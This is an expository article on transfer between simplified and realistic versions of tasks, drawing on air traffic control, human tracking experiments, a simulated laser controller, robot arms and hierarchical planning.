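# Transfer between simplified and realistic versions of a task

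## What it means to simplify a task and to transfer a strategy

In machine learning, transfer means using what a system learned on one task to perform another. The two tasks are often versions of the same job. Engineers who want a system to steer a robot or direct aircraft generally train it on a simplified version of the task, usually in a simulator, that leaves out whatever is slow to compute or hard to learn. The resulting strategy often fails on the realistic version. Strategies learned on the realistic version seem to work more often on the simplified one. How general this asymmetry is depends a great deal on what the engineers left out.

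Air traffic control is a useful example, partly because people close to the job have criticised simplified versions of it in print. A controller keeps aircraft apart inside a sector (a block of airspace) and hands each one to the next sector at an agreed place and height. Wind pushes the aircraft about, pilots take time to respond, and controllers sometimes have to renegotiate the agreements with neighbouring sectors. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, argue that academic researchers have been solving a fundamentally different task, and that this mismatch is a major reason why automated decision-making still seems distant after fifty years of work. Their own exercises, part of the British programme Project Bluebird, are more realistic, but developers can still switch off the wind, and the agreements between sectors are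 fixed beforehand.

Suppose an air traffic control system learns with no wind and with pilots who obey instantly. It can plan to pass two aircraft 5.1 nautical miles apart when the required minimum is 5, because under those conditions the actual separation always matches the plan. With a crosswind and a slow pilot, the same plan brings the aircraft closer than 5 miles. A system that learned with wind and slow pilots might plan for 7 miles, which is also enough on a still day but wastes some fuel.

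### Tasks and strategies

The standard formal model of a decision task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. In air traffic control the state would include every aircraft's position, height and heading, and the wind. The actions are the instructions a controller can give, including none. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ follows when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward is a number for each step, for instance a large penalty when two aircraft come too close and a small one for every instruction. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so that the total a learner tries to maximise is

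$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step every six seconds, a penalty ten minutes away counts slightly more than a third as much as an immediate one. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses "task" to mean such a process, but drops the discount for tasks that end on their own.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that bears on what happens next. A learner that receives the whole state can therefore ignore history. Real air traffic controllers do not receive the whole state. The magazine Aerospace America reported that they do not know the precise strength of the winds aloft or exactly how fast a pilot will climb. The partially observable Markov decision process covers this situation by adding a set of observations and the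 probability of each observation in each state. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of this kind, in which an AI system can look up the forecast wind but not the wind that actually moves the aircraft.

A strategy, which most researchers call a policy, is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system has observed. When the system observes the full state, the strategy is a function $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. When part of the state is hidden, the strategy may have to use the whole history of observations and actions. For example, a system that can't measure the wind can use its drift off course over the last minute as evidence about it.

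The target task, $M$, is the realistic version that the system is meant to do in use. A simplified task, $M'$, leaves something out of $M$. $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of strategy $\pi$ on task $M$.

### What a simplification can leave out

A relaxation is a simplification that removes constraints, so every strategy that worked before still works. A restriction removes options, such as actions or distinctions between situations. Many simplifications are neither. The difference between relaxations and restrictions matters because they favor transfer in different directions.

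| What changes | Example from air traffic control | Usually |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | No limit on the number of instructions | Relaxation |
| Noise | Every aircraft climbs exactly as predicted | Relaxation if a strategy must work under every outcome; otherwise neither |
| What the system observes | The true wind becomes visible, or different headings become indistinguishable | Relaxation if it reveals more, restriction if it reveals less |
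| Available actions | Speed changes only | Restriction |
| Other agents | No other traffic; handovers agreed in advance | Relaxation if the others only get in the way; otherwise neither |
| Time span | The run stops after half an hour | Neither |
| Reward | Only an actual loss of separation costs anything | Relaxation if a penalty disappears; neither if the weights change |
| Success measure | Arriving on time counts, margin of safety does not | Relaxation if a criterion disappears; neither if another replaces it |

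Of the ways to simplify a task, removing noise needs the most care. Still air is one of the possible wind conditions, so a strategy that works in all of them also works in still air. A strategy that only does well on average may fail there. Transfer from the simplified task to the realistic one can also fail. Pepper and colleagues warn that many methods trained on a simulator without randomness implicitly learn the exact trajectories they met there and then generalise poorly to real traffic.

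A shorter time span makes a task more lenient by hiding late consequences, but also stricter by leaving less time to finish. Other agents, whether opponents or partners, can help a strategy as well as hinder it, so one that relies on a neighbouring controller's help may fail when that controller is removed.

Published simplifications usually mix several of these. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) review the earlier literature and find that most of it omits vertical control. This relaxes the task, because aircraft no longer have to reach agreed heights, but also restricts it, because the system can no longer separate two aircraft by making one climb. Nobody can say in advance which effect will dominate. They also criticise a reward that penalises only actual losses of separation. Working controllers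 have to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. Without that requirement, a learner can settle on decisions that a professional would judge extremely unsafe.

The same paper contains a restriction that transfers upward rather well. It describes a system trained with only five actions, including small left and right turns, and a penalty that encouraged it to issue instructions in short bursts. In use, a wrapper merges each burst into a single instruction, so three turns of 10 degrees become one turn of 30 degrees. The system kept aircraft to their routes about as well as one trained with 37 actions. The large action set can do everything the small one can, but a strategy that uses all 37 actions cannot run unchanged on the five-action version.

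### Smaller instances, easier examples and coarser descriptions

One exercise can be easier than another without being a simplification in this sense. Removing the wind from every exercise is a simplification because it changes the formulation, specifically the transition probabilities. An exercise with wind but three aircraft instead of twelve is a smaller instance of the same formulation. Some exercises with twelve aircraft are also easier than others because the routes happen not to cross.

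It is risky to carry a finding from one of these comparisons to another. *Transfer Learning and Curriculum Learning in Sokoban* (2021) studied a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Features that a network had learned on puzzles with one box helped it learn puzzles with several, but features from the larger puzzles did not transfer successfully to the smaller ones. This result runs against the asymmetry, but the rules of Sokoban are the same with one box or three, and the experiment measured further learning rather than whether a finished strategy still worked.

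These kinds of simplification can overlap. Narvekar and colleagues describe Quick Chess, a series of games for teaching children chess, which starts with only pawns on a 5×5 board. The smaller board makes the game a smaller instance, but removing the king also changes the formulation, because the player no longer has a king to protect. Similarly, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) uses a single aircraft, which has to cross a flat grid 40 nautical miles on a side without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. Going from twelve aircraft to two would only shrink the problem, but going to one also removes the need to keep aircraft apart.

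Simplifying the learner's description of a task leaves the task itself unchanged, but the learner receives less information about it, or receives it in another form. A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns the same label to different states, so a strategy defined on the labels must act the same way in all states that share a label. One abstraction is coarser than another if it merges every pair of states that the other merges and at least one more pair.

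Merging states is sometimes harmless. If the colour of an aircraft affects neither its movement nor the reward, a learner loses nothing by ignoring it and may well train faster. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a small example of harmful merging. From the start state, action $a$ leads to state 2a and action $b$ leads to state 2b. Taking $a$ again leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. Once 2a and 2b are merged, taking $a$ leads to state 3 with probability 1 if the previous action was $a$, and 0 if it was $b$. The current state no longer contains everything relevant about the past, so the Markov property no longer holds.

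Giving each hidden state a weight turns the merged version back into a Markov decision process. With equal weights, action $a$ leads to state 3 half the time. A learner trained on this model would be preparing for randomness that the original task does not have.

A state abstraction restricts a strategy, which can lower performance even on familiar tasks. *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced the observations of a simulated robot, Ant, with a small set of learned concepts. Across the four tasks on which the robot had learned those concepts, the effect on final performance ranged from a 4% gain to a 23% loss.

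The way tasks are described to a learner can affect transfer between them, even when the tasks themselves stay the same. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (2026) compared two ways of encoding the same game, in which learners had to work out an unstated rule. With an encoding organised around objects, training on one rule mostly helped with related rules and hurt with incompatible ones. With the other encoding, the pattern was much less coherent, and the paper attributes the effects to incidental similarities. Transfer between two tasks therefore sometimes fails because of the input format.

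### Measuring transfer

The bluntest measure is the zero-shot success rate. Zero-shot transfer means no further training on the new task: run the strategy there and count how often it succeeds. Regret compares the strategy with the best one available for the task,

$$\text{regret}_M(\pi) = \max_{\pi^*} J_M(\pi^*) - J_M(\pi).$$

The cautious system, with its 7-mile margins, has a perfect success rate in still air but nonzero regret, because shorter routes would also have been safe.

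Other measures let the system keep learning on the new task. Later work cites Taylor and Stone's (2009) survey, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, for these measures. Time to threshold is the amount of training a system needs to reach a set level of performance, compared with a system that starts from scratch. Jumpstart is the system's advantage in performance when training on the new task begins, so it is the measure closest to zero-shot success. Researchers also compare final performance and the total reward collected during training. Whether transfer saves training overall depends on whether the time spent on the earlier task is counted. Many studies leave it out, which Narvekar and colleagues call the weak transfer setting, as opposed to the strong setting, which includes it.

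These measures can give very different results. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports four transfers, none of which gave any jumpstart at the beginning of play. A system that started afresh needed 435 rounds of training to reach the threshold. Two of the transferred systems learned faster, needing 357 and 319 rounds, and the other two learned more slowly, needing 746 and 872. The two faster systems also rank differently by total reward, since the one that needed 357 rounds collected more than the one that needed 319.

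Final performance can also hide a benefit. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026), a robot arm that had first learned a more complex job reached 90% success on a simpler reaching task with between a tenth and a third less training than an arm that started from scratch. Both arms ended near 100%. Neither figure measures how well the first arm would have done on the simpler task without any retraining.

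Whether zero-shot transfer succeeds depends heavily on how success is defined. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) tested flight strategies with an added delay of 60 milliseconds. One learned strategy without a safety certificate met its deadline in 81.5% of runs but stayed physically safe in only 2%, so its transfer would have looked decent if only arrivals had been recorded.

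Success rate and regret can also lead to opposite conclusions about transfer, which bears directly on the asymmetry. Suppose the best possible strategy succeeds 60% of the time on a realistic task and always succeeds on a simplified version. A strategy trained on the realistic task scores 58% there and 80% on the simplified version. Judged by success rate, it has transferred very well, but its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, has grown from 2 points to 20. Easy tasks raise every strategy's score, so a high score on the simplified task is weak evidence of transfer unless we know what other strategies score there.

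*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022) states that a system specialised in one environment is likely to fail in a harder one, but that transfer back to an easier one does occur. Its example comes from PINSKY, a program that evolves game levels together with players for them. Two levels were nearly identical, except that the later one had a monster in the player's shortest path. The player from the later level solved the earlier one when moved there, although its own level remained unsolved. This example illustrates the idea more than it supports it, because it covers only one pair of levels, both from the same game.

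A proper test needs four numbers. Train one strategy on the target task, $\pi_M$, and another on the simplified task, $\pi_{M'}$, and run both on both tasks with the same success measure. The asymmetry is then the conjecture that, usually,

$$J_M(\pi_M) - J_M(\pi_{M'}) > J_{M'}(\pi_{M'}) - J_{M'}(\pi_M).$$

The inequality means that a strategy trained on the simplified task loses more performance on the realistic task than a strategy trained on the realistic task loses on the simplified one. It should tend to hold for relaxations, because a strategy that meets all the demands of a task also meets any subset of them. Restrictions can reverse it, because a strategy trained on the realistic task may depend on an action or a distinction that the simplified task lacks.

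## Experiments that measured transfer in both directions

Psychologists compared the two directions of transfer long before anyone did so with neural networks. Many of them wanted to know whether learners should start with the easy or the difficult version of a task. In the usual design, one group practises the easy version and then the difficult one, while another group does the reverse.

### Tracking and steering by hand

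The early results were mixed. *Evidences of Positive and Negative Transfer Effects Between Highly Similar Perceptual-Motor Tasks* (Peters, Reil and Leonard, 1960) mentions two experiments that found greater transfer from a difficult task to an easier one than in the reverse direction. Gibbs (1951) had people wind handles and steer, and Baker, Wylie and Gagné (1950) had people turn a crank at four different speeds. Two experiments by Barch instead tested which of several starting tasks best prepared people for one fixed final task. The best was the most difficult one in Barch (1953), but an easy one in Barch and Lewis (1954).

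Holding (1962) is usually cited for a simple explanation of the results that fit, which is that the difficult task includes the easy one. Someone who can steer along a narrow track can also steer along a wide one, so practice on the narrow track is also practice for the wide one. The same argument makes the asymmetry likely for relaxations. It applies less clearly to the crank, because practice at a fast speed includes little practice at a slow one.

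Inclusion therefore depends on where the difficulty comes from. Day, who reviewed this literature in 1956, sorted the experiments by whether the experimenter had changed what people perceived, how they had to respond, or the link between the two. Peters and colleagues deliberately changed none of these. Their apparatus was a disc with 125 brass buttons in an irregular path. A student moved a pointer along the path by turning two cranks, one for left and right and one for near and far, and scored a hit for each button touched in the right order. The hard version used the same disc and cranks, but the student started at a different point and met sharper turns. It was a harder stretch of the same task, and the easy version left nothing out.

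The experiment used 120 male students. Half of them practised the easy version on the first day and half the hard version, for 30 trials of half a minute each. On the second day half of each group switched versions and the other half carried on as before. This gives all four numbers that a proper test of the asymmetry needs. By the last ten trials, everybody's scores had levelled off, and the students who had switched were still behind those who had practised the same version on both days. The size of the gap depended on how well the students had done on the first day:

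| Level on the first day | Hits lost on the easy version after practising the hard one | Hits lost on the hard version after practising the easy one |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3.32 | 0.31 |
| Middle | 3.15 | 3.05 |
| Highest | 4.66 | 3.52 |

On average, students lost 3.7 hits per trial by moving from hard to easy and 2.3 by moving from easy to hard, which is the reverse of the asymmetry. Students who switched from hard to easy ended up about one hit below those who stayed on the hard version, although the easy version normally gave higher scores.

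The difference between the two directions is less certain than the losses themselves. Peters and colleagues argued for it by noting that it had the same sign on 28 of the 30 trials of the second day, but the same students produced all of those trials, so they are not independent. Over the last ten trials, they counted a difference of about 1.1 hits between two groups as reliable. Comparing two such differences requires a wider margin, about 1.5 hits, and the difference between the directions is 1.4. They also warned against considering the result highly dependable.

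Their explanation is still useful. Students on the hard version may have learned to turn the cranks slowly and deliberately, while students on the easy version learned to turn them fast. Fast students who switch to the hard version make errors at the sharp turns and have to slow down. Slow students make few errors when they switch to the easy version, so nothing forces them to speed up, and they score fewer hits on every trial. The air traffic control system with 7-mile margins has the same problem on a still day. If Peters and colleagues had counted errors instead of hits, hard-to-simple transfer might have looked excellent.

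A later experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center came closer to testing a real simplification. In *Generalizability of Manual Control Skills between Control Tasks of Varying Difficulty*, Pieters and Zaal had people use a joystick to keep a cross on a target. The cross strayed only horizontally in the simple version, and both horizontally and vertically in the difficult one. Each person did ten runs a day on one version for five days, rested for two days, and then did five days on the other. The horizontal part of the difficult version followed the same signal and responded to the joystick in the same way as the simple version, so the difficult task was nearly the simple one with vertical movement added.

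Pieters and Zaal found that people who had spent a week on the difficult version had a larger tracking error on the simple version than complete beginners did (p = 0.035). If inclusion were all that mattered, they should have done at least as well as the beginners. On the difficult version, tracking error did not differ reliably between people who had started with the simple version and people with no prior practice.

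This is weak evidence against the asymmetry. The analysis covered only six people per group, after the experimenters dropped another six whose tracking was too poor or unsuitable for their model of the human operator. Nobody measured the two groups on a common task beforehand, so one group may have had better trackers. Several people who moved to the simple version also said it no longer held their attention. Boredom can worsen people's performance when they move from a hard task to a simple one, but there is no reason to expect it in a trained network.

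### Telling similar things apart

Experiments on discrimination, in which a person or animal learns to respond differently to two stimuli, seem at first to favour training on the easy task even more clearly. Tachi, McLaren and McLaren (2005), in *The Associability Theory vs. The Strategic Re-Coding Theory*, trace the standard finding to Lawrence (1952). Training on two stimuli far apart on some scale speeds up later learning about two that are close together, even compared with spending the same total number of trials on the close pair. Mackintosh and Little (1970) found that pigeons still benefited when the experimenters swapped the correct responses on moving from the easy problem to the hard one.

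Tachi and colleagues repeated the swapped version with 32 students and pictures of faces. They used morphing software to make four series of faces, each running in eleven steps from one real face to another. The easy problem was to press one key for face 3 and another for face 9, and the hard problem used faces 5 and 7. Some students first had 120 trials on the easy problem, with the keys reversed from how they would be in the later hard problem. The others had 120 trials on the hard problem with the keys they would use later. Everyone then practised the hard problem for 40 or 80 trials and took a test without feedback.

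After 40 trials, the students who had started with the easy problem and the wrong keys did better than those who had worked on the hard problem throughout. After 80 trials, the advantage had disappeared. A second experiment, with a bonus for learning well, showed the same pattern. Each group had only eight students, and the advantage in the second experiment was significant only on a one-sided test.

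Tachi and colleagues lean towards an explanation based on attention, in which students learn from the easy problem which features of a face predict the answer and then learn faster about those features, even if the answer changes. The strategy itself transfers badly. Pressing the old keys for the new faces would be wrong more often than right, and the students did make many mistakes just after the switch. The experiment would therefore count as a failure of transfer if measured at the switch, but as a success 40 trials later.

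None of these students moved from the hard problem to the easy one, so the experiment cannot show which direction transfers better. It does show that an easy task can prepare students well for a hard one even when it doesn't teach them a strategy that works on the hard one.

### A laser controller on three levels of difficulty

An experimenter can completely stop a learned system from learning before the switch, which is not possible with a person. Abuduweili and Liu (2022) did this with a simulated laser in *An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their system combines a train of light pulses into one strong pulse by delaying some of them until they overlap. Combining 32 pulses takes five adjustable delays. The controller observes the shape of the combined pulse and adjusts the delays slightly at each step, and its reward is highest when the pulse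 energy peaks. The timing must be extremely precise because the wavelength of the light is about a thousandth of a millimetre, so slight vibrations and temperature changes disturb the result.

The simulator has three levels. On the easy level, the delays start near their best settings, as they would after an expert had tuned the equipment by hand. On the medium and hard levels, they start at random settings, and on the hard level the average disturbance also drifts as the temperature changes. The kind of noise changes only between the medium and hard levels, although Abuduweili and Liu describe their transfer test as a comparison of noise levels.

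A strategy can depend on a simplification. One example is a traditional control method that does not learn. It tries a small random change to the delays and moves in whichever direction raises the energy. On the easy level it reached 99% of the maximum energy, better than any of the learned strategies. It reached only 62% on the medium level and 51% on the hard level, because from a random start it often gets stuck at a local maximum. TD3, the best learning algorithm on the harder levels, reached 96% on easy, 93% on medium and 85% on hard when it trained separately for each level.

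Abuduweili and Liu then took strategies trained on each level and ran them on the others without retraining (zero-shot transfer). Strategies from the hard level reached high pulse energies on the medium and easy levels. Strategies from the easier levels performed worse when moved to a harder one.

One would expect transfer in this case. The easy level's starting positions are among those that can come up on the medium level, so a strategy that works from all the medium positions also works from the easy ones. The drift in the hard level similarly exposes the learner to a range of disturbances over the course of training, because it can differ from one run to the next, although it is slow enough to treat as constant during a single run of 200 steps.

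The size of the asymmetry is unclear. Abuduweili and Liu report the transfers as curves and describe those from hard to easy as successful, but a high score on the easy level is not hard to get. A strategy transferred from the hard level could score 90% on the easy level and still be 6 points behind a TD3 strategy trained for it. Each experimental configuration was run with 20 random seeds, so a few lucky runs are unlikely to have produced the pattern. However, all three levels are simulations, so the experiments do not establish whether the pattern would hold on a physical laser.

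An older design varies the physics of the task instead of its starting position. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer and colleagues trained and tested strategies on narrow and wide ranges of dynamics, the quantities such as mass and length that determine how a simulated machine moves. The wide range contains the narrow one, so Holding's argument applies here too. Their main conclusion, though, was that ordinary learning algorithms generalised better than algorithms designed specifically for generalisation. This was early work on randomised simulators, and researchers have since made similar comparisons of easy and hard training examples for language models.

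### Ceilings and unequal training

Even with all four numbers, a two-way comparison can go wrong because the two tasks have different scales. Moving the terms of the asymmetry conjecture around gives an equivalent inequality,

$$J_M(\pi_M) + J_{M'}(\pi_M) > J_M(\pi_{M'}) + J_{M'}(\pi_{M'}).$$

So the asymmetry holds exactly when the strategy trained on the target task has the higher total score over both tasks. If scores on the simplified task are all near the maximum, the comparison depends almost entirely on the target task, and the strategy trained on that task will nearly always have the higher total.

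Suppose a random strategy succeeds 90% of the time on a very easy task, a strategy trained for that task succeeds 98% of the time and a transferred one 96%. On the hard task the corresponding figures are 5%, 85% and 65%. The raw losses are 2 points and 20 points, which looks like a tenfold asymmetry. But training was worth only 8 points on the easy task and 80 on the hard one. In both cases the transferred strategy lost a quarter of what training could achieve. Dividing each loss by the gain over a random strategy removes most of the ceiling effect,

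$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{J(\text{trained here}) - J(\text{transferred})}{J(\text{trained here}) - J(\text{random})},$$

although the result becomes unreliable when the denominator is very small, as it is on a task that almost any strategy can do.

The robot-arm experiment in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* has a ceiling effect. In its simplest task, reaching, the arm only has to move to a given point. In the harder tasks, it has to push an object, slide it, or pick it up and place it somewhere, sometimes with an obstacle in the way. The paper concludes that knowledge from the complex tasks transfers effectively to reaching, partly because final performance stayed the same. But final performance was near 100% in every condition, so it could not have shown a benefit.

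The experiment also transferred much less than a strategy. The learning method uses an actor network, which chooses the movements, and critic networks, which estimate how good those movements are. The experimenters copied only the first layer of the critics, started everything else afresh, including the whole actor, and then trained all the layers. They never ran a strategy from one task on another, so the experiment measures only whether a partly trained critic speeds up later learning.

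As a measurement of learning speed it favours the simple task in most cases:

| Direction | Success rate to reach | Steps with transfer | Steps from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching to pushing with an obstacle | 70% | about 100,000 | 500,000–700,000 |
| Reaching to picking and placing | 90% | 650,000–700,000 | 700,000–750,000 |
| Reaching to picking and placing with an obstacle | 70% | 1.5–1.6 million | about 1.3 million |
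| Pushing or picking to reaching | 80% | 4,000–5,000 | 6,000–7,000 |

These are approximate readings from learning curves over three runs. The row where transfer slowed learning is especially uncertain because final success varied by more than 20 points between runs. It averaged 57% with transfer and 67% without. The paper suggests that an arm trained to reach freely may keep trying approaches that the obstacle blocks, but notes that the experiments do not isolate this cause.

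Unequal training makes the two directions even harder to compare. Reaching was allowed 20,000 training steps, and pushing was allowed a million. Training on reaching first takes 20,000 steps and shortens training on pushing with an obstacle by at least 400,000, whereas training on pushing first takes a million steps and shortens training on reaching by perhaps 2,000. The simple task is therefore by far the better place to start if the earlier training counts toward the total, though both directions help if it doesn't. The hard task's critics may also have been better because they had fifty times as much training, not because the task was harder. Giving both tasks the same number of steps would not solve the problem, because 20,000 steps are enough to master reaching but far too few to master pushing.

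### What to compare a transferred strategy with

The choice of comparison can change the sign of a transfer effect as well as its size. The National Academies' *Transfer* defines positive and negative transfer by comparison with learning the new task without an earlier one. By that standard, both groups of switchers in the experiment with the brass buttons showed positive transfer, because they did far better in their first five trials on the new version than beginners had done on it the day before. Both groups showed negative transfer when compared with students who had practised that version all along. The first comparison shows whether the earlier practice was wasted, while the second helps in deciding whether a strategy trained on one version is good enough for another.

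Many studies of learned systems compare the transferred strategy only with its own score on the task where it learned, which mixes up the quality of the transfer with the difficulty of the two tasks. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved strategies for attacking simulated networks from one simulator to others without retraining. With features matched by hand, a strategy won 99.1% of its runs in the original simulator and 47.4% in a new one. With an additional learned step to align the two simulators, the figures were 60.5% and 45.2%. Saika and colleagues present the smaller drop, 15 points instead of 52, as evidence of a representation that holds across simulators. But the two strategies did about equally well in the new simulator, and the drop shrank because the second strategy did much worse in the original one.

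The alignment step did make a difference in a third simulator, whose descriptions of the network were less similar. There the aligned strategy won all 20 runs and the unaligned one won none. Saika and colleagues showed that strategies can sometimes move between network simulators, but they did not test any pair of simulators in the reverse direction, so it remains unknown whether that transfer would be easier.

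Experiments on people also cannot fully separate transfer from retraining, because a person keeps learning from the first second of the new task. In the experiment with the brass buttons, the closest thing to a zero-shot measurement is the first trial after the switch, when both groups of switchers scored clearly below the students who had not switched. Most of the other evidence is about later practice. The students with the swapped keys showed that how well a strategy works immediately is different from how well it supports further learning. A designer who plans to freeze a system before putting it to use mainly needs a strategy that works immediately.

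Few results pass all of these checks. Among the learned systems, only the optical experiment tested finished strategies in both directions without retraining. It supports the asymmetry, in a simulator where the hard conditions include most of the easy ones, but the size of the effect relative to what training could achieve on each level is still unknown. Among the studies of people, the brass-button experiment has the best comparisons, but it measured practised performance, and its results point weakly the other way. The handle-winding, steering and crank experiments favour the asymmetry, though the people they measured could also keep learning. The robot-arm, face and network-simulator studies are not evidence for either side, because the first never transferred a strategy and the other two did not test the reverse direction.

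## How dropped constraints make transfer one-sided

Holding explained the early steering results by noting that the difficult task includes the easy one. His explanation becomes a short proof once its three assumptions are explicit:

1. The simplified task only removes constraints and adds none.
2. The strategy can run on the simplified task unchanged, so it doesn't need an observation or an action that is missing there.
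3. Success means the same thing in both tasks.

Suppose a strategy succeeds on the target task $M$ if it meets every requirement on a list $C$, and the simplified task $M'$ keeps only some of those requirements. Meeting the longer list means meeting the shorter one, so if $S(M)$ is the set of strategies that succeed on $M$, then

$$S(M) \subseteq S(M').$$

If a simplified task only drops requirements, every strategy that succeeds on the target task also succeeds on the simplified one. The reverse is true only if the dropped requirements were redundant. For example, dropping a rule that aircraft must stay 3 miles apart changes nothing if another rule already keeps them 5 miles apart. Dropping the 5-mile rule instead would allow strategies that fail on the target task.

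The argument also applies to the many trained strategies that succeed only some of the time. If every run that succeeds on the target task would also have succeeded without the dropped constraint, the strategy's success rate on the simplified task is at least as high as on the target task.

The proof doesn't establish how often simple-to-hard transfer fails. Suppose 1,000 strategies work on the simplified task and 600 of them also work on the target. A strategy picked at random would transfer 60% of the time, but learners don't pick at random. Satisfying a constraint usually reduces reward, so a learner that maximises reward tends to end up with a strategy that breaks the constraints the simplified task leaves out. For example, the air traffic control system that trained in still air planned for 5.1 miles because wider margins burn more fuel.

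### A bridge and a detour

A driver has 20 minutes to make a delivery. The route over a bridge takes 10 minutes and a detour takes 16. In the simplified task, the bridge is always open. In the target task, it is closed 30% of the time, and a driver who finds it closed has to turn back, making the whole trip 35 minutes.

| | Simplified task | Target task |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge: deadline met | 100% | 70% |
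| Detour: deadline met | 100% | 100% |
| Bridge: average time | 10 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Detour: average time | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |

Both routes meet the deadline on the simplified task, so a system trained there will choose the bridge if it gets any reward for speed. On the target task, it then misses 30% of its deadlines. A system that learns to meet the deadline on the target task has to choose the detour, which never misses the deadline on either task.

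The asymmetry applies to meeting a requirement, and it reverses when strategies are compared by average travel time. On the target task, the bridge strategy averages $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 35 = 17.5$ minutes, only 1.5 minutes more than the detour. On the simplified task, the detour takes 6 minutes longer than the bridge. Hard-to-simple transfer therefore adds four times as much travel time as simple-to-hard transfer.

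If the bridge is closed with probability $q$, the bridge strategy averages $10 + 25q$ minutes on the target task. It is slower than the detour by more than 6 minutes, the detour's loss on the simplified task, only if $q$ is above 0.48. If $q$ is below 0.24, the bridge is faster on average. A system trained on the target task to minimise average time would then choose the bridge too, and at $q = 0.2$ it would miss one deadline in five. Training on the target task helps with the deadline only if the reward reflects it.

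The inclusion argument also holds for average times, provided both tasks have the same time limit. With a limit of 17 minutes, the detour succeeds on both tasks and the bridge strategy succeeds only on the simplified one. The argument doesn't apply when success is measured against the best average time, because that time is 16 minutes on the target task and 10 on the simplified one. If success means averaging within 2 minutes of the best, the limits are 18 and 12 minutes, so the bridge strategy succeeds on both tasks and the detour succeeds only on the target.

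### Plans that ignore preconditions

Research on automated planning has a well-developed theory of dropped constraints. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Each action has effects, which are the changes it makes, and preconditions, which must be true before it can happen. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1973) presented ABSTRIPS, a planner that first ignores the less critical preconditions and later adds steps to satisfy them. *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning* (Yang, Tenenberg and Woods) compares this approach to planning a trip from Toronto to a conference in Sydney, where a traveller would probably plan the flights first and work out how to get to the airport later.

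In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang give the example of a robot that has to get to the next room through a closed door and leave the door closed. The robot must open the door, go through, and close it. If the planner ignores whether doors are open, going through is enough. This one-step plan fails in the full task because the door is closed, but the three-step plan still works in the simplified version, with two unnecessary steps.

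The same is true of every plan, because ABSTRIPS doesn't change the effects of actions. A given list of actions passes through the same states with or without the dropped preconditions, and the simplified version only has fewer preconditions to check. Yang and colleagues point out that this holds whichever preconditions the designer drops.

Planning researchers picture the simplified version above the full one, so for them "upward" means hard-to-simple. Bacchus and Yang use the term "upward-solution property" for the guarantee that if a full plan exists, so does a simplified plan that the planner can turn into the full plan by adding steps. A planner can go further than ABSTRIPS and delete every mention of the dropped conditions from states, effects and goals as well as from preconditions. Knoblock notes in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* that even then, whatever a planner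 can prove in the full version it can also prove in the simplified one, though the reverse does not always hold.

These plans are fixed lists of actions that don't depend on observations, so they can run unchanged even when the simplified version represents the world in less detail. Strategies that react to observations don't have this advantage.

### How often a simplified plan survives

The guarantee in the other direction is the downward refinement property, which holds if the planner can turn every simplified plan into a full one whenever a full plan exists (Bacchus and Yang, 1991, *The Downward Refinement Property*). It demands less than zero-shot transfer, because the planner may repair the plan by adding steps. Even so, Bacchus and Yang later described it as a strong requirement that often fails in practice. The robot's task has the property if the robot can open every door. If one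 of two doors is locked and there is no key, a plan that uses that door works in the simplified version, but no added steps will make it work in the full one.

Designers can rule out some of the ways refinement goes wrong. Knoblock's program ALPINE chooses which conditions to drop so that filling in the details never undoes what the simplified plan achieved. He notes that this doesn't guarantee a full plan exists. ALPINE still led to shorter plans and much less search on several sets of problems, including robot planning and machine-shop scheduling.

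Dropped details can also interact. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* found that Sacerdoti's method implicitly assumes that the preconditions it treats as details are independent, and can slow planning when they aren't. A robot might need a free hand to open a door and both hands to carry a box. Either requirement is easy to restore alone, but a plan to carry the box through the door may fail when both are restored.

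Bacchus and Yang later replaced the all-or-nothing downward refinement property with a probability. In their model, a planner works down through several levels of detail. Each plan has $B$ candidate refinements at the next level, and the planner can refine any given plan with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $p = 1$, the property holds. Otherwise, the planner may follow a plan through several levels before it discovers a dead end and has to go back.

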